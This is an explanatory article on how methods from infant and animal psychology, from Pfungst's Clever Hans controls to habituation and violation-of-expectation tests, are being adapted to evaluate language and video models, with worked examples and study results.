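# What developmental and comparative psychology methods contribute to evaluating AI systems

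## How do psychologists test subjects who cannot explain themselves?

Developmental psychology is the study of how minds change from birth to adulthood, and much of its research concerns infants and small children. Comparative psychology is the study of the minds of other animals, often by giving several species the same task. Psychologists can ask adults what they saw or how they solved a problem, but a six-month-old infant or a crow cannot answer such questions. Researchers in both fields instead arrange a situation, record what the subject does, and argue about which ability could have produced that behaviour.

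AI researchers have begun to borrow these methods to test language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Unlike animals, these models can explain, apologise and describe their own apparent limitations, as *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out. But they learned from people's descriptions of human thinking, and they can produce a plausible description of themselves whether or not it is accurate. Their training and the instructions in their prompts also change how they present themselves. So there is good reason to treat them, too, as subjects that cannot explain themselves, and to look at what they do.

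### Clever Hans

Behaviour can mislead as badly as words. The standard example is Hans, a Russian trotter that a former mathematics teacher named von Osten was showing to visitors in a Berlin courtyard in 1904, free of charge. Hans answered questions in German by tapping his right forefoot, moving his head, or walking to an object and pointing at it with his nose. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports that when asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. He also gave the dates of weekdays, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

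Some observers credited the horse with thought, others with an enormous rote memory, and professional trainers assumed a trick. One critic thought the signals came from von Osten's slouch hat, but another successful questioner usually wore no hat. Other theories involved smell, body heat and rays from the human brain.

That September, thirteen men, among them a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the horse over two days. They found no tricks and no unintentional signals of any kind known at the time, and they recommended a serious investigation. The commission took no position on whether Hans could think, and Stumpf later complained that many people thought it had said he could. Its controls were also flawed. In one test, von Osten crouched out of sight behind another questioner, and Hans still made very few errors, but the new questioner was asking simple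 sums and knew the answers, so he could have cued the horse himself.

Oskar Pfungst, a co-worker of Stumpf's, ran the decisive experiments that autumn. He showed Hans number cards that nobody else present could see, then repeated each question when the questioner knew the number. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. In other trials, Hans wore large blinders. The questioner stood where the horse could hear but not see him, then stepped into view and asked again.

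| Test | Condition | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | Questioner knew the answer | 42 | 98% |
| Reading a number | Questioner did not know | 49 | 8% |
| Adding two whispered numbers | Questioner knew the answer | 31 | 94% |
| Adding two whispered numbers | Questioner did not know | 31 | 10% |
| Large blinders | Hans saw the questioner | 56 | 89% |
| Large blinders | Hans did not see the questioner | 35 | 6% |
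| Large blinders | Observers could not tell | 11 | 18% |

Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not, so fatigue could not explain Hans's failures. Von Osten also argued that Hans sensed when a questioner was ignorant and lost respect for him. The trials with blinders rule this out, because Hans failed even though the questioner knew the answer.

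An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows why the quality of a control matters. In 39 of 108 trials, the observers could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he was right in 72% of those trials. Von Osten counted them as trials without vision, which made it appear that the horse needed no visual signal.

Pfungst eventually noticed that people bent forward very slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. They did not know they were doing it. Once Pfungst had learned to make the movements deliberately, he could get any answer he liked without asking a question. Years of carrots and bread for correct answers had taught the horse to watch people very closely.

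### Rival explanations

In an ordinary demonstration, Hans would tap the same answer whether he could add or was watching the questioner, so ten thousand more demonstrations would not have shown which explanation was right. It took a situation in which one explanation predicted success and the other failure to tell them apart. Most experimental work on infants and animals follows the same pattern. Researchers list the explanations that fit the behaviour so far, then build a condition in which those explanations predict different results.

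Pfungst reasoned in advance that if Hans answered correctly when nobody present knew the answer, von Osten would have won the argument. Failure would show only that the horse depended on something in his surroundings. A control can rule out one explanation without identifying the right one, so Pfungst planned to remove the senses one at a time, starting with sight and moving on to hearing, smell and touch if necessary.

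A *construct* is the general ability that a researcher wants a test to measure, in this case arithmetic. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the test measures it. Von Osten's demonstrations had almost none, because they measured skill at reading people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an AI example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*: a test of analogical reasoning has construct validity to the extent that its scores predict the more general ability to reason by analogy. Validity also depends on who takes the test, since a schoolchild who writes 9/10 under the same sum, alone at a desk, has probably added the fractions.

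*Performance* is what a subject does on a test, and *competence* is the underlying ability, which the test result may not reflect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and gives the example of a child who fails a question about someone's mistaken belief because she does not understand the wording. Hans, by contrast, performed well without the competence. Philosophers have tried to define the link between the two precisely. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, which *Just aware enough* (2026) adopts for machine learning, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed, under suitable conditions, when it "tries". "Reliably" excludes lucky successes. "Suitable conditions" allows for a subject that fails because of the set-up, but researchers can still disagree about which conditions are suitable.

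*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test of common sense, consists of fewer than 300 handwritten puzzles. These are now freely available online (Ivanova, 2023, *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models*), so a model may solve one because the puzzle was in its training data. Developmental psychologists guard against a similar problem by showing infants objects that no infant has seen. Contamination is harder to guard against because outside researchers cannot inspect all the training data of a commercial model when its maker keeps the data private.

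### Morgan's canon

When experiments have not yet distinguished between plausible explanations of an animal's behaviour, comparative psychologists traditionally follow Morgan's canon, named after Conwy Lloyd Morgan. They prefer the explanation that appeals to "lower" mental faculties over "higher" ones. The lower explanation is usually associative learning, in which an animal learns to link a sight, a sound or its own action with what follows, as Pavlov's dogs linked a bell with food.

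The usual objection to Morgan's canon is that nobody has shown why the lower explanation should be more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes several versions of this objection. Researchers disagree about what makes a faculty "lower", and they can reach different verdicts by measuring simplicity in different ways. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argued that the single hypothesis that chimpanzees understand something of what others perceive and want can explain the results of many experiments, whereas the supposedly simpler account needs a new behavioural rule for each result. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick rejects the canon because he considers it a blanket bias towards lower explanations.

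On one reading, Morgan based his canon on evolution rather than simplicity. He reasoned that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and should therefore be rarer in nature. That may be a fair starting point for studying a horse, but it doesn't help with a language model, which has no such ancestry.

Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* recounts how fear of reading human minds into animals led scientists to deny complex cognition that later researchers found in apes, then in crows and parrots, and recently in octopuses and honey bees. Anthropomorphic bias is attributing human abilities to a system because its behaviour looks human, while anthropocentric bias is denying a system an ability because it fails, or succeeds, in a way humans do not. Morgan's canon protects against anthropomorphic bias but encourages anthropocentric bias when applied mechanically. Researchers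 can protect against both with a better experiment, if they can think of one.

### What counts as a response

With infants, psychologists most often record looking time, the number of seconds a baby keeps its eyes on a display. If babies look reliably longer at one display than at another, they can tell the two apart. Why they look longer is harder to say, because babies sometimes prefer what is new and sometimes what is familiar. *ManyBabies 5*, a large-scale study of these preferences, describes their causes as poorly understood. Kominsky, Lucca and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity and validity in infant research*, address the concern that simple animated shapes may not convey an abstract idea such as causality to babies at all.

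Psychologists test animals mostly by observing their choices. Western scrub jays, for example, hide food in many places and come back for it later, but they avoid searching where they hid a worm if it has had time to spoil. Researchers infer from such choices that the birds remember what they hid, where, and when.

Researchers can study a language model's written answers and the probabilities behind them. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. A researcher can give it "The keys on the table" and compare the probability of "are" with that of "is", without asking anything about grammar. Researchers can also use these probabilities to calculate prediction error. For a single token, this is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The error is 1 bit if *p* was one half and about 6.6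 bits if it was one in a hundred. For a video world model, which learns to predict how a filmed scene continues, the error is the distance between the predicted continuation and the real one. Prediction error is the closest machine equivalent of looking time, in that neither measure requires the subject to understand a question.

The type of response a test requires can change the result. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) applied an idea from research on children, that a task makes demands beyond the ability being tested. Several small models assigned higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, but did badly when asked to judge the sentences explicitly. Testing only explicit judgements would have underestimated the models' ability.

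Probabilities can also mislead, since a model may favour an answer only because the word is common. Ivanova suggests a check similar to Pfungst's, which is to leave out the question and see whether the preference remains.

### From benchmarks to experiments

Most AI evaluation instead uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a rule for scoring them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, evaluators compute performance from a task, a dataset and a metric, and then, if they are interested in a cognitive ability, infer from the performance whether the model has it. The published result is usually the percentage of correct answers, a measure on which Hans did very well.

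Mitchell lists what such a percentage leaves out: whether the model would give the same answer if asked twice, whether its score would hold up under changes that would not trouble a person, how it would do on another test of the same ability, and how it reached its answers. In one study of 11 language models, which Science News covered in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, just reordering the options in a multiple-choice benchmark could change performance.

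The idea of testing machines the way psychologists test animals predates chatbots. The 2019 Animal-AI Testbed adapted experiments from comparative psychology into about 300 tasks for artificial agents in a simulated world. Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist at Stanford, made an early case for a similar approach to language models in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023). He starts from the fact that nobody knows what abstractions lie behind these models' behaviour, and suggests that children are an alien intelligence that psychologists already have years of practice in questioning. In December 2023, Ivanova published ten do's and don'ts, most of them about shortcuts, controls and fair comparison with people.

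Mitchell brought the proposal to a much larger audience with *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Her argument begins with a mismatch. AI systems had passed human scores on many benchmarks and still struggled, in ways people do not, with real tasks that call for the same abilities. She put part of the blame on AI researchers' neglect of established experimental methods, and offered six principles:

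1. Be aware of your own anthropomorphic bias. Her example is a photograph of a monkey that appears to smile; in monkeys the expression signifies terror.
2. Doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and design controls for the alternative strategies that could produce the behaviour. Clever Hans belongs here, and Mitchell thinks this may be the most important of the six.
3. Vary the test items, to find out whether the ability holds up and generalises.
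4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Consider performance and competence separately.
6. Analyse failures and welcome negative results. If a model gets 88% of the items right, look at the other 12%.

Most of the list applies to experimental science in general, not only to research on babies or animals. Psychologists add long experience with subjects that succeed for unexpected reasons, and a habit of challenging one another's explanations with new experiments. Mitchell thinks AI conferences discourage that habit by treating replication as unoriginal, though she grants that AI researchers now vary their test items more often than they used to. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, takes up other parts of the programme by calling for private test items and for human baselines on the same tasks.

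Mitchell has since published the six principles in *AI Magazine*. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) summarises five overlapping principles that other researchers drew from work on animal cognition. All of these principles concern experimental design, and researchers can adopt them without giving a machine any test made for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that researchers should stop using human tests for AI altogether.

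## Can habituation experiments be run on machines?

Habituation is a declining response to a repeated stimulus. A baby who is shown the same toy repeatedly looks at it less and less. If the baby then looks longer at a different toy, the baby can tell the two apart. Psychologists call this recovery dishabituation, and they have used it to study abilities ranging from early vision to speech perception. The method needs no instructions or spoken answers, so it should suit a subject whose words are unreliable. But it depends on the subject losing interest through repetition, which AI models don't do.

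### The infant procedure

Laboratories differ in the details. In *Visual habituation in deaf and hearing infants*, each trial showed an object for at most 20 seconds. The baseline was each infant's average looking time over the first three trials. The researchers kept showing the object until the average over three consecutive trials fell to half the baseline or less, up to a limit of 18 trials. They then ran test trials, some with the old object and some with a new one. The experimenter did not know when the test phase had started.

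Here is how that might go for one infant, with invented looking times:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Test, old object | Test, new object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 16 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

The baseline is 14 seconds, so the target is 7. Trials 5 to 7 average 7.7 seconds, which is still too high. Trials 6 to 8 average 6.3, so the test begins. The infant looks at the new object for 12 seconds and at the old one for only 5, so she has noticed the difference. The test includes the old object because a baby may simply become more alert, which would increase looking at both objects. If looking increases for neither, the infant may have missed the difference or may be tired, so the researcher learns little.

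Such a criterion gives each infant as much exposure as she needs, though it is partly arbitrary. *The Novelty Effect as a Predictor of Language Outcome* set the threshold at half the mean of the first two trials, under which this infant would have reached the test one trial earlier. Many experiments instead use familiarisation, which gives a fixed number of exposures whether or not the response has declined. This is simpler to run, but some infants will reach the test before they have habituated to the old object.

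### Why infants sometimes prefer the familiar

Those infants may look longer at the old object than at the new one. Hunter and Ames proposed in 1988 that infants look at whatever they still have something to learn from. An infant who has only partly taken in the old object goes back to it and prefers something new only after finishing with it. The ManyBabies 5 Team designed its study to test predictions from this account. But without a measure of how much an infant has left to learn, researchers can use the account to explain either preference after the fact.

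RANCH (Rational Action, Noisy Choice for Habituation) is a computer model that turns the idea into numbers. It treats looking as a series of noisy glimpses, from which the model builds up an estimate of what an object looks like. Before each new glimpse, it calculates the expected information gain:

EIG = E[ KL( P(μ, σ | z₁ … zₜ₊₁) ‖ P(μ, σ | z₁ … zₜ) ) ]

The z's are the glimpses, and μ and σ are the centre and spread of the object's appearance. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one more glimpse would shift the model's estimate, and E averages over what that glimpse might show. Looking tends to continue while this expected shift is large compared with a fixed value for looking elsewhere. Glimpses of an object change the estimate a lot at first but barely at all later, so looking declines. A new object raises the expected shift, and looking recovers.

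RANCH's developers showed an animated animal up to nine times to 103 infants aged seven to ten months. The infants' looking time fell steadily as they saw the animal more often, and after eight or nine exposures they looked longer at a new animal than at the familiar one. They showed no sign of preferring the familiar animal at any stage, contrary to what Hunter and Ames predicted.

Another version of RANCH, driven by surprisal (how improbable the latest glimpse was), matched both infants and adults less well. This matters for AI evaluation, which usually substitutes prediction error for looking time, because the two can differ. For example, random static on a screen is unpredictable at every moment, but watching it teaches nothing, so surprisal would stay high long after most people had looked away.

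RANCH is incomplete too. It measures similarity with an image-recognition network, so the distance from one chicken to two chickens is the same as the distance from two to one. *Surprise isn't symmetrical* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a reanalysis of data from 468 adults, whose looking recovered more when one item became two than when two became one. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for how interesting people found each picture to begin with. So, at least in adults, looking depends on more than how different two pictures appear.

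### Exposure without boredom

Developers normally freeze a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before people use it. If a researcher shows such a model the same picture in a hundred separate sessions, it starts the last session in the same state as the first, with no fatigue or learning carried over.

The researcher can instead expose the model to the repeated stimulus by putting it into the model's *context*, the text or images that the model processes along with the test item. Alternatively, she can train the model further on the stimulus, which changes the weights.

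Repetition in the context often lowers a language model's prediction error, and the resulting curve can look a lot like habituation, but simple copying could explain it. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes *induction heads*, components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve the token that followed it. This would lower the error without anything resembling waning interest. Further training also lowers the error, but the researcher decides how much training there is, and the model has no way to end a trial as an infant does by looking away.

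Machines have one advantage over infants in these experiments. A researcher can restore a model to exactly the same state and test it once with the old stimulus and once with the new, whereas an infant has to take the tests one after the other and gets more tired as she goes.

Direct habituation tests of language and video models still seemed to be rare in 2025 and 2026. Researchers who adapt infant tests for models often drop the looking measure. In the Looking While Listening test, for example, an infant sees two pictures and hears a description of one, while an eye tracker records where she looks. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), a benchmark for vision models, turns this into a multiple-choice question that the model must answer with A or B. This may be a reasonable vocabulary test, but the model has to follow an instruction, which the original test was designed not to require.

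### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Researchers who want to keep more of the infant design usually choose familiarisation followed by a test trial. The best-documented example is the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021). It consists of short silent animations, seen from above, of a simple shape (the "agent") moving around a grid towards other shapes. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials in which the agent behaves consistently, followed by a test trial with an expected or unexpected outcome.

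One task comes from a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Infants repeatedly saw a hand reach left for a ball rather than right for a bear. After the toys switched places, infants looked longer if the hand made the same movement to the left but toward a new goal, the bear. In BIB's version, the agent goes to the same object eight times, the two objects swap places, and the agent then goes either to its old object in the new place or to the other object in the old place.

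This design controls for visual novelty because the unexpected outcome looks more like the familiarisation trials than the expected outcome does. An observer that reacted only to visual novelty would therefore react more strongly to the expected outcome.

Eight short videos are far too few to train a neural network from scratch, so Gandhi and colleagues supplied 28,000 background episodes, all with expected outcomes, to teach the networks how the grid world works. The networks then received the eight familiarisation trials of each test episode as context. They therefore got exposure through both training and context, and far more of it than any infant would get.

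*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) compared three such networks with 11-month-olds, who watched the videos at home over Zoom. The main experiment had 58 infants and 288 testing sessions across six tasks. Two of the networks predicted the agent's next movement, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. Each network's highest prediction error on any frame of the test trial served as the counterpart of looking time.

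The infants looked longer when the agent switched to a new object (p = .049) and when it took a needlessly roundabout path (p = .008). The networks reacted to the roundabout path more strongly than the infants did, but none of them treated the agent as having a preferred object. Gandhi and colleagues had found that two of the networks tended to predict a move to whichever object was closer, and the third had learned the object's location instead of its identity.

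Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) did much better with a very different kind of system. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, they hand-coded the assumptions that agents have preferences among objects and vary in how efficiently they pursue them. The model updates its estimates of both after every trial. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior over the agent's preference between two objects, and the agent chooses the same one eight times. Bayes' rule then puts the probability of the same choice next time at (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. For efficiency, the model assumes that the agent picks each action *a* in situation *s* with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(*s*, *a*)), where Q is higher for actions that lead to the goal more efficiently. If β is zero, the agent moves at random, and if β is high, it nearly always takes the most efficient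 route. After eight inefficient trials, the estimate of β is low, so another detour is no longer surprising.

The percentages below show how often each system correctly rated the expected outcome as more likely than the unexpected one. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the task tests | Infants looked reliably longer at the unexpected outcome | Movement network, frames taken separately | Movement network, frames in sequence | Video network | Bayesian model |
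|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents want objects, not places | Yes | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% | 99.7% |
| Agents take efficient paths | Yes | 94.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Different agents have different preferences | No | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| An agent may change goals if the first is out of reach | No | 76.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% | 99.7% |
| An agent fetches a key only if it needs one | No | 67.0% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 98.5% |

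The Bayesian model received the positions of the objects directly instead of video, and it had built-in knowledge of how keys and locks work. Its scores show that the right assumptions are enough to solve the tasks, but not how a system could learn those assumptions from video.

BIB's correct answers come from earlier infant studies, but the 11-month-olds tested on it did not show most of the expected responses. Stojnić and colleagues offer plausible reasons. In the task with two agents, for example, the new agent appeared only in the expected outcome, and infants may have looked at it because it was new. Still, a system that gets nearly everything right on BIB does better than the infants it is supposed to resemble.

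The sixth task, which is not in the table, showed infants an agent that had been inefficient from the start. Infants did not look reliably longer when it continued to act inefficiently (p = .119). Stojnić and colleagues nonetheless conclude that infants expect efficiency even from such agents, because this result did not differ significantly from the result for efficient agents. The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that infants expect the same of both agents.

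They also calculated the distance between each network's pattern of responses and the infants' pattern, which ranged from 0.297 to 0.492. A hypothetical model that reacted identically to every video scored 0.143, closer to the infants than any of the real networks. This result counts against the networks, but it also reflects how little the infants reacted on most tasks. The Association of American Universities ran a news story on the study headlined *Infants Outperform AI in "Commonsense Psychology"*. The clearest support for that headline comes from a single task, the one about preferred objects.

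In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*, Hein and Diepold (2022) later tested a video transformer, a newer type of network. It matched the infants more closely, though their error analysis still found weaknesses. All of these systems are tiny by current standards. Results on BIB for the large models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, so the benchmark provides little evidence about what today's systems can do.

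### Marcus's rule-learning experiment

The simplest habituation experiments test whether a subject can tell two stimuli apart. This test is unnecessary for a language model given two different tokens, because they have different entries in its vocabulary. The method becomes interesting when everything in the test is new except an abstract pattern.

In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues played three-syllable sequences to seven-month-old infants. Some heard an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The test used new syllables, so only the pattern could be familiar. Infants looked longer towards the speaker when it played the unfamiliar pattern, which suggested that they had learned something more abstract than particular sounds.

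Thoma and Roth (2022), in *Is the Computation of Abstract Sameness Relations Human-Like in Neural Language Models?*, adapted this design for three language models, BERT, XLNet and GPT-2. They replaced syllables with random tokens and put 16 sequences following one pattern into the context, then presented a sequence of new tokens. They added up the prediction errors on its second and third tokens, leaving out the first because no pattern could predict it. Each published score is the average of 12,288 measurements.

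If the models had learned the pattern, their error should have been lower on ABA after ABA examples and lower on ABB after ABB examples. But all three models had the lowest error on ABB whatever came before. A fixed bias toward ABB could mask some learning, but learning would still have made the gap between ABA and ABB error smaller after ABA examples than after ABB examples. In the published scores, BERT's error was 1.75 bits higher on ABA than on ABB after ABA examples, and 1.68 bits higher after ABB examples. XLNet shows the same tiny difference in the wrong direction, and GPT-2 shows none.

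The failure may be partly due to the set-up. GPT-2's error was around 57 bits for two tokens, whereas guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 possible tokens would give an error of about 31 bits. Thoma and Roth wondered whether random tokens were a poor choice. In an informal trial, they gave the much larger GPT-3 a few sequences of ordinary syllables, and it continued the ABA pattern correctly.

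Later work showed that at least one larger model has this ability. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-70B two complete examples of a pattern made from random tokens and asked it to finish a third. It was right 95% of the time. They found that some components in the early layers mark each token by its role, A or B, according to which other tokens it matches. Components in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and later ones retrieve the token that fills it. To test this account, they copied internal activity from a run in which a token had played the role of A into a run in which the same token played B, and the model's output shifted as predicted.

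Whether a network works this way seems to depend on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. They measured how often swapping the internal representation of a role made a network give the other rule's answer. When any token could appear in either role, the swap worked 98% of the time. When each token appeared only as A or only as B in training, the swap hardly ever worked, even though those networks also scored near the maximum on ordinary test items. They could answer those items by remembering which tokens were A and which were B. With a small vocabulary, such networks failed once the researchers reversed the roles, so they had achieved their high scores by a different and more brittle method.

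The infant result has become less certain. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated Marcus's experiment in four laboratories with 96 infants, using the original sounds and procedure. The infants showed no difference in looking time between the two patterns. Thoma and Roth may therefore have held their models to a standard that infants do not reliably meet, although one failed replication does not overturn about 60 related experiments. The finding about the machine now has better support, but finishing a sequence on request is a different task from looking towards a loudspeaker.

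### Using machines to test the infant method

Researchers can also use programs to test claims about infants. If a simple program produces the same results as infants, the infants' results do not prove that they have a more sophisticated ability. Aubret and Triesch applied this reasoning to mental rotation, the ability to imagine an object turning, in *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models* (December 2025).

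In the usual infant experiment, a baby habituates to a video of a block figure swinging back and forth through 240 degrees. The baby then sees either the same figure or its mirror image swing through the remaining 120 degrees. If babies look longer at one than at the other, researchers infer that the babies recognised the original figure by mentally rotating it. Some have concluded from this evidence that infants as young as three months are capable of mental rotation.

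The last view in the habituation video is almost the same picture as the first view in the test, so a baby could match the two without mentally rotating anything. Aubret and Triesch trained a vision network on about 219,000 videos that circled everyday objects, then showed it block figures from a range of angles. With no rotation step, they compared the network's internal representations of the habituation and test views, and counted the object as familiar if its test views had a closer match among the habituation views than the mirror image's did.

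The network told the original from its mirror image when the gap between habituation and test views was 20 degrees or less, a range that covers the usual infant experiments. Comparing the images' raw pixels produced a similar trend. The result depended on using the single closest match; averaging over all the views did not work. Aubret and Triesch know of no independent evidence that infants use one strategy rather than the other.

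At larger gaps the network's preference reversed, and the mirror image registered as more familiar than the original object. An earlier study had found the same reversal in infants, who looked longer at the mirror image when the gap was tiny and longer at the original object when it was 54 degrees. The study attributed this to a switch from preferring novelty to preferring familiarity. The network's result suggests a simpler possibility, that from those angles the original object looked less like what the infants had seen before. If so, the infants preferred novelty at both gaps, and the researchers had misjudged which picture was new.

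This does not show that infants cannot mentally rotate objects. The network had seen far more objects from all sides than a young infant is likely to have, so a baby may not be able to use the same shortcut. Aubret and Triesch recommend a harder test, using block figures and gaps of more than 20 degrees, where matching views no longer gives the right answer.

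## What does it show when a model is surprised by an impossible event?

Habituation can show that a baby tells two things apart. Psychologists use a method called violation of expectation to find out what she expects to happen. They show her an impossible event and a similar possible one, then compare her reactions. AI researchers now use this method on video models, where "surprise" means the model's prediction error and does not imply that the model feels anything.

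The method grew out of a dispute about object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget hid objects while babies watched, and found that those younger than eight or nine months typically did not search for them. He concluded that they could not yet think about a hidden object. Another psychologist, Bower, objected that searching also takes coordination, so a baby might know where a toy is and still fail to reach for it. He devised tests that did not require searching, such as checking whether babies' eyes anticipated an object's return from behind a screen. According to *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), his objection held up, but other researchers found flaws in his experiments or failed to replicate them.

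### The rotating screen

In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman habituated infants aged five and a half months to a screen that swung 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. They then put a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, which suggests that they expected the hidden box to still be there and to block the screen.

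A preference for novelty cannot explain this, because the infants had already watched the full swing until they lost interest, whereas the shorter swing in the possible event was new to them. The preference for the full swing disappeared when the box stood outside the screen's path or was absent. Later work found the same response to the impossible event at four and a half months, and at three and a half months in infants who habituated quickly.

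Researchers soon found that they did not need to habituate infants first. In one experiment, infants watched a gloved hand let go of a box, either on a platform or in mid-air beside it. The box stayed where it was in both cases, and infants looked longer when it floated. When the hand kept hold of the box, infants showed no preference.

### Is longer looking just a visual preference?

Critics such as Haith, and Cohen and Marks, replied that babies may look longer at an impossible event for purely visual reasons. For example, the rotating screen moves further in the impossible event, and Rivera and colleagues presented evidence that infants prefer more motion. But when the box was out of the way, infants saw the same longer movement and did not prefer it, which counts against this explanation. Every new experiment still needs its own controls, and a critic can usually find another visual difference.

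In some experiments, looking time doesn't distinguish impossible events from new ones. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, habituated 20 six-month-olds to a hand placing a toy behind a screen, which then dropped to reveal the toy. Half the infants next saw the hand hide a different toy, and that toy appeared. The others saw the hand hide the familiar toy, but the different one appeared. Looking time rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The groups did differ in how often infants turned to look at their parent, on average 1.9 times after the impossible switch and 1.1 times after the ordinary change. Looks to the parent are a promising measure but not yet an established one, since each group had only ten infants.

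Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of how infants reason about objects and agents, with 1,899 infants in all. They calculated two differences for each study:

- violation effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event
- visual novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last habituation or familiarisation trial

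The expected event in these studies is visually new but breaks no rule, so researchers can use it to calculate the effects of both unexpectedness and visual novelty. Infants looked 2.1 seconds longer because an event was unexpected (0.29 standard deviations) and 1.7 seconds longer because it was visually new (0.24 standard deviations). These effects are too small for a researcher to learn much from any one infant.

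Different factors predicted the violation effect and the visual novelty effect. The visual novelty effect was larger in studies that used habituation instead of familiarisation, and in infants who habituated faster, but neither factor predicted the violation effect. The violation effect was smaller in older infants, whereas age did not predict the visual novelty effect. Across the field as a whole, these differences are good evidence that the violation effect is not only another reaction to visual change, but they don't rule out that explanation for a particular experiment with poor controls. The violation effect may also be somewhat inflated. One check suggested that journals had favoured positive results, another did not, and corrections reduced the effect to between 0.17 and 0.23.

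### How researchers calculate a surprise score

A video model has no eyes to turn away, so researchers measure how wrong its predictions are. Suppose that a model processes 16 frames of video at a time. The researcher gives it the first few, called the context, and it predicts the rest. Some models predict pixels. Others predict an internal representation, a set of numbers that the network computes for each small patch of the video. The researcher then feeds in the real continuation and measures how far it is from the prediction:

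E = ‖predicted future − actual future‖₁

The bars with the small 1 mean that she takes the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers and adds them up (or averages them). She then moves a little further along the video and repeats the calculation, and finally averages the errors over the whole video. The surprise score for a pair of videos is

S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

In a hypothetical test, two videos show a ball rolling behind a screen, which then lifts. The ball is still there in the possible video and gone in the impossible one.

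| Part of the video | Error, possible | Error, impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls towards the screen | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ball is hidden | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Screen lifts | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Scene after the screen has lifted | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.535 | 0.550 |

The surprise score is 0.550 − 0.535 = 0.015. It is positive, so the researcher counts this pair as correct. A model whose scores were positive or negative at random would get 50% of pairs right.

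The lifting screen raises the error in both videos because it reveals things that are hard to predict. Subtracting one error from the other removes this shared difficulty. This matters a lot in practice because surprise scores are tiny. In the study of Meta's V-JEPA model described below, the average score for object permanence was about 0.008, while the errors themselves were around 0.57. Errors varied by more than 0.008 from one scene to another, so without the matched possible video it would be hard to tell an impossible event from a complicated one.

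### The first machine tests

DeepMind researchers were among the first to apply the method to AI. In *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018) trained a network on computer-generated videos of ordinary events and tested it on five concepts, including object permanence and solidity. They measured surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's estimates before and after each frame, because earlier research had found that this quantity predicts how long people look at something. Most later studies use plain prediction error, which is easier to compute but can be high when there is nothing to learn, as with random static.

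Piloto and different colleagues followed in 2022 with the Physical Concepts test videos and PLATO, a model that represents a scene as separate objects. By then, another group, led by Ronan Riochet, had created IntPhys, a benchmark that uses simple animated scenes to test object permanence, continuity (objects do not jump from place to place) and shape constancy.

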